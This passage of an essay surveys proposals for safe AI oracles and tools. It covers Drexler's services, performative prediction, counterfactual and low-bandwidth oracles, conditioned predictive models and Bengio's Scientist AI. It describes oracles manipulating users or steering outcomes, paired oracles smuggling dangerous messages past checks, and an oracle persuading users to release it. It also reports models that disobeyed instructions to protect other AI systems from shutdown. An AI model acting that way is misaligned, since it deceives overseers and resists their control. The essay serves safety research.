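Gwern's second argument is that agents become more capable because they choose what to learn from. For example, the institute may want to find the lowest dose of a drug that kills a culture of tumour cells. There are 1,024 possible doses, the highest is known to work, and any dose above the lowest effective one also works. A scientist who fixes all the tests in advance needs 1,023 of them to be sure of the answer. A scientist who chooses each test after seeing the result of the last one can start in the middle, rule out half the doses, and repeat, which takes ten tests. In simple problems like this one, the number of random examples needed to reduce the error rate to *ε* grows in proportion to 1/*ε*, while the number of well-chosen examples grows only with log(1/*ε*).

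A system that makes its own choices also reaches situations that its training data never covered. AlphaGo's developers first trained the Go-playing program to predict moves from records of human games. They then had it play against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength and exposed it to positions that no human game had reached. A system that learns only from experts' records can do surprisingly badly in situations outside those records, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so leave no record of how to recover from them. A chemistry tool trained only on published experiments could have the same gap.

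Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. An agent can decline to act and just answer, so it can do anything a tool can. He notes that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so a laboratory with a fixed budget might still build a tool that works better than the agent it could have built.

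The evidence for the second argument is good, but it supports a weaker claim than the essay's title suggests. The dose-finding program selects its own experiments and beats every fixed plan, yet it follows a rule that can be stated in one sentence and gives no reason to worry about its goals. Good researchers need to choose what to look at next, but that doesn't mean they need goals that persist after the question is answered. Karnofsky's tool could display each of the ten tests for a technician to run. The only drawback would be waiting for ten approvals, which is the speed problem in Gwern's first argument.

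Many of his other examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of a text to process more closely. A model may make millions of these choices for one answer, so nobody could approve each of them, but they don't affect anything outside the computer. The hard cases for a research oracle are choices about which physical experiments to run, when there are too many for people to follow.

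### Research divided among services

The strongest defence of the tool side came from the engineer Eric Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) started from how companies already produced AI. Developers train a system, test it, release it and later replace it with a better one. The released system doesn't need to contain the machinery that trained it. Drexler proposed that AI could reach and pass human ability in every field this way, as a growing collection of services. Some of these services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself.

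Drexler's main example was translation. A superhuman translator would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task would still end when it returned the translated text. Training it harder for quality and efficiency would make it focus its computation even more on the text. Drexler argued that instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, come mainly from open-ended final goals that extend indefinitely into the future. A system whose task ends when the translation is finished has no use for such instrumental goals, however intelligent it is.

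The institute could divide up its drug search in the same way. One service would predict which compounds bind to a protein, another would work out how to make them, and others would look for toxic effects and design the trial. Staff would decide what passed from one to the next. Only the institute, and no single system, would pursue the goal of curing pancreatic cancer over ten years. Staff could also have services criticise each other's work. Drexler considered collusion between services easy to disrupt, though this depends on the services being different enough from each other, as it did for the multiple oracles in the 2012 plan.

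Drexler answered the worry about manipulative advice by distinguishing two kinds of system. One chooses advice by the expected results of giving it, and the other chooses plans by the results they would have if people carried them out. For example, one treatment might lengthen patients' lives by ten months but sound unpleasant and have a 20% chance of being adopted, while another would add four months and have a 90% chance. The first system multiplies each benefit by its chance of adoption, which gives 2 and 3.6 months, so it recommends the worse treatment. It could do better still by making its recommendations more persuasive. The second system assumes adoption, so it recommends the better treatment and gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

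On speed, he distinguished basic research on AI methods from real-world applications. People could guide and monitor basic research without taking part in every step, so oversight need not slow it much. He also expected competition to give organisations little reason to hand over strategic decisions. The six-year trial supports this last view, since careful deliberation would barely slow the trial. The thousand rounds of experiments before it are harder to reconcile with his view.

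The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* that many tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, need general intelligence because they have few past examples to learn from. Drexler agreed that some services would need broad knowledge and the ability to learn as they went, but denied that this made them agents. Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train. Developers might get general reasoning by letting AIs compete in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo played against itself, and the AIs could develop something like drives along with it. Drexler argues in his report that human-like abilities don't imply human-like goals, though he accepts that this kind of training carries risks.

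On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander also argued that if a service that hands its plans to a person is less effective than an agent, somebody will want the agent. Drexler answered that services would already do whatever people might want from a self-transforming agent, including building agents for particular tasks. Few people would then have a reason to build the dangerous kind. Alexander wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler expected so little pressure to build it.

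Drexler's answer is convincing about agents that endlessly rewrite themselves, which few customers need. It is less convincing about agents with long assignments, because his own model allows them as long as the task is bounded. Debugging a program is bounded, but running the institute's cancer programme for the next ten years is technically bounded too, and an agent with that assignment would have good reason to stay switched on and control the budget. The services model gets its safety from short, narrow tasks, and customers have an interest in making them longer and broader. Drexler listed the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study, and warned that services could cause harm directly or help people build dangerous agents.

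### What companies built

For several years after Drexler's report, AI developed more as Karnofsky had hoped than as his critics had feared. Training by prediction produced language models that could translate, write code and discuss medicine, but that acted only when a user prompted them. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* still described current systems as tools that respond to individual prompts and keep no objectives from one interaction to the next. It predicted that this would change because users would prefer a system that could conduct a research project to one that could solve an equation.

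Developers did turn tools into agents. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, defines an agent as a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, keeps track of the situation, chooses an action, carries it out and adjusts to the result. By this definition, a model that gives one answer becomes an agent when software keeps calling it and feeding back what happened. Genewein and colleagues list some of what these systems have done. One translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Another found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. Agents also work in teams, including on drug research, where they hold tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. According to Hale (2026), in *The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic*, OpenAI was reporting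 by October 2026 that the use of agents was rising across Europe but still lagged behind other markets.

Gwern was therefore right about what people would choose. Turning tools into agents was also fairly easy, as Karnofsky's description implied. If only the second step separates the two, anyone with the program can replace "display" with "execute". One of Karnofsky's readers had joked that only crickets would remain after a tool found a plan for peace on earth and the user pressed Enter as it asked.

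*How are AI agents used?* (2026) shows how gradually a tool can become an agent. It classifies 177,000 software add-ons for AI models by whether they let a model perceive, reason or act. A model that can only read sensors has little direct effect, while one that can click a mouse can do a wide range of office work. The institute could let a model read its laboratory records this year, order chemicals next year and run the robots the year after, without any single step looking like a decision to replace a tool with an agent.

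These choices provide much less evidence about whether a very capable tool is feasible. Companies would have built agents even if tools were just as intelligent, because customers pay more for finished work. Genewein and colleagues think high ability can in theory be separated from agency, but they expect autonomy to spread because human feedback is slow and expensive.

Drexler's predictions were also only partly right. He expected developers to get broad abilities mostly by combining specialised systems, but one general model now translates, programs and proves theorems. But most agents do work on tasks with a definite end. The agent that translated the program into another language had nothing left to do once the new version worked, which is close to what he meant by a bounded service.

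The institute also can't get Karnofsky's tool just by taking away an agent's permissions. Developers have trained today's strongest models with rewards on multi-step tasks. Without its add-ons, such a model can only answer questions, but it keeps any planning habits it learned. The institute would then have something closer to the confined oracle of 2012 and would need many of the same safeguards. To find out whether a true tool can match an agent at research, somebody would have to train one from the start with a comparable budget. Scientist AI, a predictor meant to have no stake in outcomes, is an attempt at something similar. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) places any agency in the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, where people can inspect it.

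Genewein and colleagues raise the deeper problem that answering questions may not stop a system from being an agent. An oracle's answers are actions, and if the world it deals with persists from one question to the next, those actions have lasting effects. They call such an oracle an agent with a narrow range of actions. Even if its only goal were to minimise its future prediction errors, it would have an incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions. For instance, an oracle that the institute scored on its yearly forecasts of drug trials could steer money towards small variations on familiar drugs, which would make its forecasts more accurate but the research worse.

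Google Maps, Karnofsky's original example, has a similar difficulty. Gwern points out that it changes the traffic it predicts, because so many drivers follow its directions. Google also profits when people use the app and, he assumes, constantly tests variations on them to increase their use. The company and its software together might count as a large agent, even though the part that scores the routes has no aims.

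Whether an oracle's training rewards influence matters more than whether we call the oracle an agent. When developers train a model to predict existing text, its outputs cannot change that text, so the training does not reward influence. Much the same is true of a bounded service of Drexler's kind if its score depends only on its current task. But if a company retrains its oracle every month to keep users satisfied and coming back, the training will favour answers that change what users want and ask for next. This could happen even if the oracle only answered questions and its users were free to ignore every answer.

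## Oracles rewarded only for answers nobody reads

Scoring an oracle on accuracy can reward it for influencing people, as scoring it on user satisfaction can, although accuracy seems the safer measure. A forecast can be right because the oracle worked out what would happen, or because people acted on the forecast and made it come true. Predictions don't change most scientific facts, since a compound melts at the same temperature whatever anyone predicts. But if an oracle forecasts that a line of research will fail, funders may drop it and cause it to fail.

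Suppose that if nobody announces a forecast, a bank has a 10% chance of a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If an oracle announces a probability *p*, some depositors panic and the real probability of a run becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The oracle's developers penalise it by the squared error, which is (1 − *p*)² if there is a run and *p*² if there isn't. Its expected penalty is 0.1 + 0.6*p* − 0.6*p*².

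| Announced probability | Real probability after the announcement | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Only an announcement of 0.5 matches the probability it produces, but it has the highest penalty. The oracle does best by announcing that a run is either impossible or certain. Both announcements are false, but they make the outcome easier to predict. Their penalties are equal, so the score does not favour the one that makes a run less likely. If depositors were slightly more nervous and the probability became 0.1 + 0.82*p, the oracle would do best by announcing a certain run.

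Squared error is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. That guarantee assumes that the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, but most work on scoring rules has taken it for granted.

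### Forecasts that stay true once people read them

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this feedback made economic forecasting impossible with statistics and economic theory alone. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). On a graph of outcome against forecast, an unbroken line from the left side of the square to the right has to meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. For the bank, they meet at 0.5.

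Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the problem to machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction. They called a model stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces, and optimal if it has the lowest error after its effects on the world. In the bank example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the two ways of reducing error as learning and steering. Announcing that a run is certain is very poor learning, since the penalty would be 0.9 if depositors ignored it, but the announcement steers them into a panic that lowers the penalty to 0.1.

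In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a system built only for accurate forecasting ends up interfering with the world. Whether a real system would do this depends on how its developers train it. If they reward each announcement according to what happens afterwards, the training favours forecasts of 0 or 1. If they instead collect data, retrain the model as though those data were fixed, and repeat, its forecast of a bank run rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.18, 0.244, and about 0.45 after ten rounds. Perdomo and colleagues proved that such retraining settles on a stable model if the model's influence is weak enough. This retraining doesn't reward steering, but it still raises the bank's chance of a run from 10% to nearly 50% without anyone intending it.

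*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a general version of this result. A predictor can pass every calibration test on the outcomes it has influenced and still have the largest possible error. The bank forecast of 0.5 is a simple case. Runs happen exactly as often as the oracle announces, but any other announcement would leave the outcome less uncertain.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that a different scoring rule can encourage honesty, but only in part. With two possible outcomes, they could bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they liked by making the stakes rise exponentially with the forecast. Such a rule would lead the bank's oracle to announce 0.55 when the real probability was 0.54. But the penalty for a small error would have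 to be about 600,000 times larger when the true probability was two thirds than when it was one half, so training would barely correct errors near one half. They proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

Even an honest forecast can do harm by helping to cause what it predicts. In another bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an oracle could announce a 10%, 60% or 90% chance that the bank will fail, and any of the three would prove accurate once announced. Announcing 90% would probably ruin the bank.

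### Hiding some of the answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to reward the oracle only when its answer could not have influenced anything. Their "counterfactual oracle" gives its answer, and then a random device decides, with some small probability, whether to hide it. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people see the answer. The reward is

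*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it.

The oracle doesn't know whether anyone will read its answer, so it should answer as if nobody will. In the bank example, its best answer is 0.1, which has an expected penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for announcing 0 and 0.90 for announcing 1. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst about the oracle, including that some answer would persuade its users to release it. The oracle would gain nothing by giving that answer, because it gets no reward when anyone reads what it says. The 2012 idea of making an oracle indifferent to being read had the same purpose, but it required designers to calculate a correction for every possible answer.

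The design works only if the oracle cares about nothing but its reward for the current question and cannot influence the random draw or tamper with the automatic scoring. People must also not ask a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. If the first oracle predicted that they would, it would forecast a world in which people had read the second answer, and the steering could start again.

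Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors never saw a forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If they did see it, a company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 when the published forecast was 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. Investors could still have used them to rank the companies, since publication raised profits by the same 30%, but not to decide what a share was worth.

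A cancer institute would find it difficult to check the hidden answers. Suppose it asks how many months each of 1,000 compounds would add to patients' lives, and hides 1% of the answers. It then has to test about ten randomly chosen compounds in patients without knowing the oracle's predictions. The oracle may have expected some of these compounds to be useless or toxic, so an ethics board would have good reason to refuse the trials. If the institute skips them, it can't reward the oracle, and the answers it does read become less reliable. The design is much more practical for laboratory measurements that take three days and endanger nobody. Even then, the oracle learns only from hidden answers, so at a rate of 1% it takes half a million questions to produce 5,000 training examples.

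*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so the institute could read every real answer. But the oracle's accuracy would depend on how well its designers had modelled a world in which nobody reads its answers, and the institute would have no hidden cases to check their model against.

The other drawback is that each answer predicts what will happen if nobody reads it. When the bank's oracle announces 0.1, the real probability becomes 0.18. This can be an advantage for warnings. A health ministry asking how many people an epidemic will kill mostly wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, and hopes to prevent those deaths. It is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to know how a field will develop once researchers have the oracle's results.

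Scientists could therefore ask about things they could measure by a set date, such as the result of an experiment they are prepared to run. They could not hold a long discussion with the oracle, or ask it why something happens unless they had a way to score the explanation. In a 2019 forum post titled *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for useful questions that fit these limits. One entrant suggested that people promise to wait a week if the answer stayed hidden, and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves, based on that week's events. The oracle would try to predict that message, which could include scientific papers. The entrant also warned that if people chained such messages together to reach further ahead, a hostile AI built years later could write one of them. In the discussion he agreed that it would partly help to stop using oracles for a week whenever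 a one-week answer stayed hidden.

Removing the oracle's motive to steer also doesn't limit who else reads the answer. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two rivals each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if they choose the same place. Without advice, each expects half the treasure. If an oracle tells only one of them where it is, that player expects three quarters, but if it tells both, each expects only half. They also proved that, in a broad class of contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, if public advice always lets a defender find the best strategy, it also lets an equally capable attacker find his.

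### Choosing from a short list

The second design from Armstrong and O'Rourke lets people read every answer but limits what the oracle can say. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" picks from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. This adds a reward to the 2012 idea of narrowing the output channel. If the list contains the shares on a stock exchange and the question is which will do best this week, the reward could be (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of shares and *r* is the rank of the chosen one. The oracle then earns 1 for picking the best share and 0 for picking the worst.

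A short list of allowed answers limits the damage that steering can do, but the oracle still has a reason to steer. If the bank's oracle may only answer "run" or "no run", whichever answer it gives has a 90% chance of coming true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which naming an answer doesn't change which answer is best. Questions about share prices are doubtful, since investors may bid up whatever the oracle names. A good question is which of forty compounds binds most tightly to a protein.

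The short list does make it possible to ask for some judgments that nobody could define in advance. To find promising research, a funder could ask the oracle to pick one project. The funder would then choose another at random, fund both for a year and reward the oracle according to how much better its project did. The assessors can judge for themselves what "better" means, but they would have to assess the projects without knowing which one the oracle picked, or the oracle's reputation could decide the result. The method also requires the funder to pay for a randomly chosen project every time.

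If people consider any message of five binary digits safe but need a longer answer, they might ask two oracles for five digits each, which allows 1,024 possible answers. But if they can score the first half only after reading the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. To prevent this, people have to check and reward each part before asking for the next, which rules out many problems whose parts make sense only together.

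### Forecasts used to choose a treatment

Steering can also happen when people ask for several forecasts and act on the best one. Suppose one treatment works for 60% of patients and another for 10%, and a doctor will give the next patient whichever has the higher forecast. If forecasts are scored by squared error, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.24 for the first treatment and 0.09 for the second, because the second treatment's outcome is easier to predict. The oracle can improve its expected score by claiming that the first treatment never works, since the doctor then uses the second and nobody tests the false claim.

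*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reviews this problem, which Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified in 2010. One known solution is for the doctor to choose partly at random, so that every treatment has some chance of being used and its forecast tested. But some patients then get a treatment that the doctor believes is worse, and if the chances are small, the oracle needs a lot of data to learn from these random choices.

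The paper's own solution is to make several oracles compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. Suppose the doctor follows whichever forecast is highest. If a second oracle honestly gives the first treatment 60%, the doctor uses it, and the liar's penalty is 0.6 while its rival's is 0.24. Leading the doctor to the more predictable treatment no longer helps either oracle, since it makes the task easier for both. This is a stronger reason to use several oracles than the 2012 plan offered, because colluding can't benefit both sides. But the oracles still need to differ, since two identical copies would always tie, whatever they said.

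*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* also uses forecasts that depend on something people observe later, and scores them on both that observation and the outcome. For the bank, this would mean asking the oracle for the whole relationship, 0.1 + 0.8*p*, instead of a single number. A regulator could then see that the risk stays at 10% if nothing is announced, and the regulator, not the oracle, would choose what to announce.

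### Predicting what human researchers would write

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, considered whether people could safely get research from a language model that only predicts text. Users would give the model an opening that usually precedes good work by human researchers, and it would predict the rest. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it produced text saying that no single solution existed. When they added the name of a research group and the words "Technical Report", it produced a report that claimed to present one. The change in the opening doesn't make the second text better research, because the opening only gives the model information about what the author claims.

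A predictor of this kind might still produce work that no living scientist has done, by predicting what a group of people would write after years of further study. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that it would be safer than an agent, because its output would be the sort of thing people write. The danger is that the most likely author of such work may be an AI system. In 1990, someone who saw an exceptionally strong chess game could assume that people had played it, but by 2022 the players were almost certainly computers. AI systems have since begun to prove open mathematical conjectures, so a brilliant proof is now weaker evidence of a human author too.

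Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to people solving some problem within a year. It also assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists and would publish a false solution to manipulate its readers. If users ask the model to continue a paper that solves the problem this year, the hostile AI is ten times as likely as a person to be the author, and the model will write its best guess at what such an AI would say. If they ask for a result that people had a 1 in 10 chance of achieving, the chance of a hostile author falls to about 1%. A model can produce dangerous text in this way without being hostile or especially intelligent.

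Hubinger and colleagues considered many remedies and found none sufficient. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but some would probably get through, and a hostile AI could also persuade people to write what it wanted. Users could describe a world in which a disaster had destroyed the factories that make computer chips, but that doesn't rule out an AI built before the disaster. They could split a problem into many small requests, but if each has an independent 1% chance of a hostile author, a hundred requests would produce one answer from a hostile author on average. Feeding one answer into the next request is worse, because a year's research appearing overnight is itself a sign that an AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that people should ask for no more than the model can do, and that it is essentially impossible to safely get work beyond the ability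 of any conceivable human society this way. A research oracle built on their plan could outdo today's scientists only by doing work that people might have done with more time.

Self-fulfilling forecasts are a problem here too. Training on old text doesn't reward a model for steering events with its forecasts, but it also doesn't teach the model to ignore its own influence. A model that considers its influence when users ask about the future could fit the training data as well as one that ignores it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly concludes that an oracle that took no account of its own effects would be ideal, but that training is unlikely to produce one by default and nobody yet knows how to make it more likely.

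Hiding the answer, as the counterfactual oracle does, would only partly help, because other AI systems might predict the hidden answer and act on their predictions, so the answer could affect the world even if nobody read it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore thought users would probably have to ask about worlds with no powerful AI. But as AI spreads, such a world becomes a less likely explanation for any text the model is given, and the less likely the world described in the request, the more likely the model is to attribute the text to an AI that has concealed itself.

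## Scientist AI, a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

The text predictors that Hubinger and colleagues studied estimate what somebody would write, so a request for brilliant research may return a guess at what a hostile AI would publish. In 2025 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, proposed training a predictor to estimate instead how likely a statement about the world is to be true. His design, Scientist AI, treats what people write as evidence that needs explaining. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

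Bengio blames both kinds of training for the unwanted goals that researchers have found in current models. A model that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and one rewarded for pleasing people may learn to manipulate them. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he mentioned models that disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He thought imitation explained this better than rewards did, since humans tend to protect others like themselves.

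*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), says that agency depends on intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. The confined oracle of 2012 had very few actions open to it, but its designers had to assume that it might have goals. LawZero hopes to train a system that never acquires goals.

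### From documents to probabilities

Software first rewrites each training document as a record of who said what, where and when, which LawZero calls contextualisation. From such a record, a model can learn that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth" without learning the false claim as fact. The software reserves a separate, factual format for direct measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of executed programs. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe, and the predictor still has to assess from all the evidence whether it is.

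The predictor learns to give a probability for any statement, assuming that other statements are true. It is trained to match the posterior, the probability obtained by combining prior beliefs with all the data. The prior beliefs favour explanations with short descriptions.

Suppose the national cancer institute asks whether drug K lengthens the lives of patients with pancreatic cancer. The manufacturer reported that it does, and forty review articles repeated the report. A hospital then published its own patients' survival times, which show no benefit. A model trained to predict text would tend to repeat the claim, since 41 documents make it. Bengio concedes that good language models discount fringe claims, but he argues that they still learn mistakes that most people make. Scientist AI would treat the 41 documents as records that somebody made the claim. The reviewers relied on the manufacturer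 and would probably have written the same thing whether or not K works, so their articles should barely change the probability that it does.

A second trained component, the explainer, proposes hidden causes that could account for the records. Its proposals must always include the claim itself, so whenever a source asserts that K works, the predictor has to estimate the probability that it does. The explainer can also add other causes, and here it suggests that K helps only patients with a certain mutation, which was common in the manufacturer's trial and rare at the hospital. The figures below are invented.

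| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Chance of the manufacturer's report | Chance of the hospital's result | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K helps nobody | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| K helps all patients | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| K helps only patients with the mutation | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.14 |

The predictor calculates each posterior by multiplying the three numbers before it and dividing by the sum of these products across all rows. K has a 16% chance of helping somebody. If the explainer had not thought of the mutation theory, and that theory's prior probability had gone to "K helps all patients", the answer would have been 4%. The institute also learns that nearly all of the 16% comes from the mutation theory, and can decide whether to run a trial on patients who have the mutation. Scientist AI would not press for the trial because, as Fornasiere and colleagues write, it averages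 over theories that fit past observations equally well and has no drive to find out which is right.

The explainer doesn't have to be as trustworthy as the predictor. It can make misleading or self-serving suggestions, because the predictor estimates how likely each one is. This leaves room for creative hypotheses, but the system's trustworthiness then depends entirely on the predictor.

The scaffold then queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if people get the answer and if they don't. A guardrail compares the two probabilities as log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would increase the log-odds by at least a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and the chance of a mass poisoning is 1 in 10,000 if the answer is withheld. The answer about K leaves that chance unchanged, so the institute receives it. A recipe that raised the chance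 to 1 in 1,000 would add 2.3 to the log-odds, so the guardrail would block it. The guardrail would also block the self-fulfilling forecast of a 50% chance of a bank run, if its designers had listed bank runs as a harm.

Whoever chooses the harms and the threshold therefore decides which answers the institute never sees. Bengio says society should choose the threshold. The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option, which is often untrue in medicine. If a doctor urgently needs to know a dose and the system refuses to answer, the patient may die. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the paper in which Bengio and his colleagues set out their formal argument, acknowledges that such cases need separate analysis.

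### Training that ignores consequences

None of this would help much if training rewarded the predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier writers on oracles had expected developers to reward the oracles for making good predictions in the future. That reward would give an oracle a motive to seek computing power or make the world more predictable.

Scientist AI's training has to be consequence-invariant, meaning it must not favour one predictor over another because of what its answers cause. Developers fix the data before training starts and score the predictor only on how well it explains them. They can't train several versions, release them all and keep the one that is most accurate in use. If the institute acts on a forecast and records what happens, that record can enter the data for a later training run as one more observation. The counterfactual oracle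 needed hidden answers to remove the reward for steering, but Scientist AI's training uses no rewards from released answers, so people can read every answer the guardrail lets through.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. During training, it has to predict what would happen if it announced each of many different probabilities. Training doesn't reward it for favoring one announcement over another. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring these forecasts are accurate remains an open problem.

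*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also gives a mathematical definition, based on swapping future outcomes that the prior treats as equally likely. In one of its examples, a counter starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up is whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as it is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could therefore steer the counter toward 10 without losing accuracy, by announcing 3/4 whenever the counter was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above. Up and down are symmetric in this example, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give "up" from +3 the same probability as "down" from −3. The steering predictor gives them 3/4 and 1/4, so it is not consequence-invariant.

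A predictor that steered the counter towards zero would satisfy the definition, because it would treat both directions alike. The definition excludes a preference between two outcomes only if some such symmetry swaps them, and the paper does not analyse how many useful symmetries the real world has. For example, such a symmetry rarely swaps a patient's recovery and death. The exact relationship between this definition and the plain rule against rewarding consequences is also unsettled.

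The rule may be hard to follow outside the laboratory. A company might train each predictor properly, then keep the designs that customers like and drop the others. It would then be selecting predictors by the effects of their answers. The paper rules this out too, but a company with competitors would be reluctant to ignore its customers' preferences.

### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

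Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, but the paper's main theorem limits the probability. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with using a system that never answers.

Training gives each predictor a loss, a penalty that is zero only if it matches the posterior exactly. The theorem sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. Before training, the network's internal numbers are random, and a certain share of the random networks in each band would be dangerous. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest such share in any band. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a band. At every step of training,

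P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it has the same upper bound.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one random network in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, so *R*<sub>shell</sub> is 10⁻⁹. If training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

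Bengio and his colleagues argue that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to badly harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

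They add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the estimate depends enormously on independence, and mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that underestimates the harm done by flattery might misjudge all 10,000 messages for that one reason, and the share of such predictors could be close to 1%. In the appendix, they accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors can vary widely between predictors with little change in loss.

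The argument that *C*<sub>bad</sub> is small is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards dangerous predictors. I think this is the more important half only because rarity alone proves little. Networks that model tumour biology accurately are also extremely rare among random ones, and training has to produce them.

Training finds those networks because it rewards accuracy. It is still unclear whether anything that makes a predictor more accurate also makes it more dangerous.

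### Whether the theorem assumes its conclusion

The theorem assumes that *C*<sub>bad</sub> exists, and the proof does not show that it is small. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls the theorem "algebraic" given that assumption, and says that neither *C*<sub>bad</sub> nor *R*<sub>shell</sub> can be computed directly in practice. The theorem therefore identifies the two quantities that matter, but the case for safety depends on informal arguments about their size.

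For readers who reject the assumption, the paper offers a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, the predictor eventually will be too. But this holds only in the limit, and people would be using a predictor whose training stopped short of it.

Experiments could show that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is too large, for instance by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but confirming that it is small is much harder. By the 3/*n* rule from the institute's random checks, researchers would have to sample about three billion predictors from a band without finding a dangerous one to be 95% confident that the dangerous share was below one in a billion. They would also need special methods to sample the low-loss bands, which matter most, because random networks almost never have a loss as low as a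 useful predictor's.

Another worry is that training might produce an inner optimiser, a network that has learned to pursue a goal of its own although nobody rewarded it for that. A network that predicts people has to model planning, and it might come to use the same machinery to pursue its own goal. Bengio and his colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter. To cause serious harm, an inner optimiser would have to get many risky answers past the guardrail. Either its plans would appear in the explainer's statements, where people could inspect them, or its false estimates would increase its loss.

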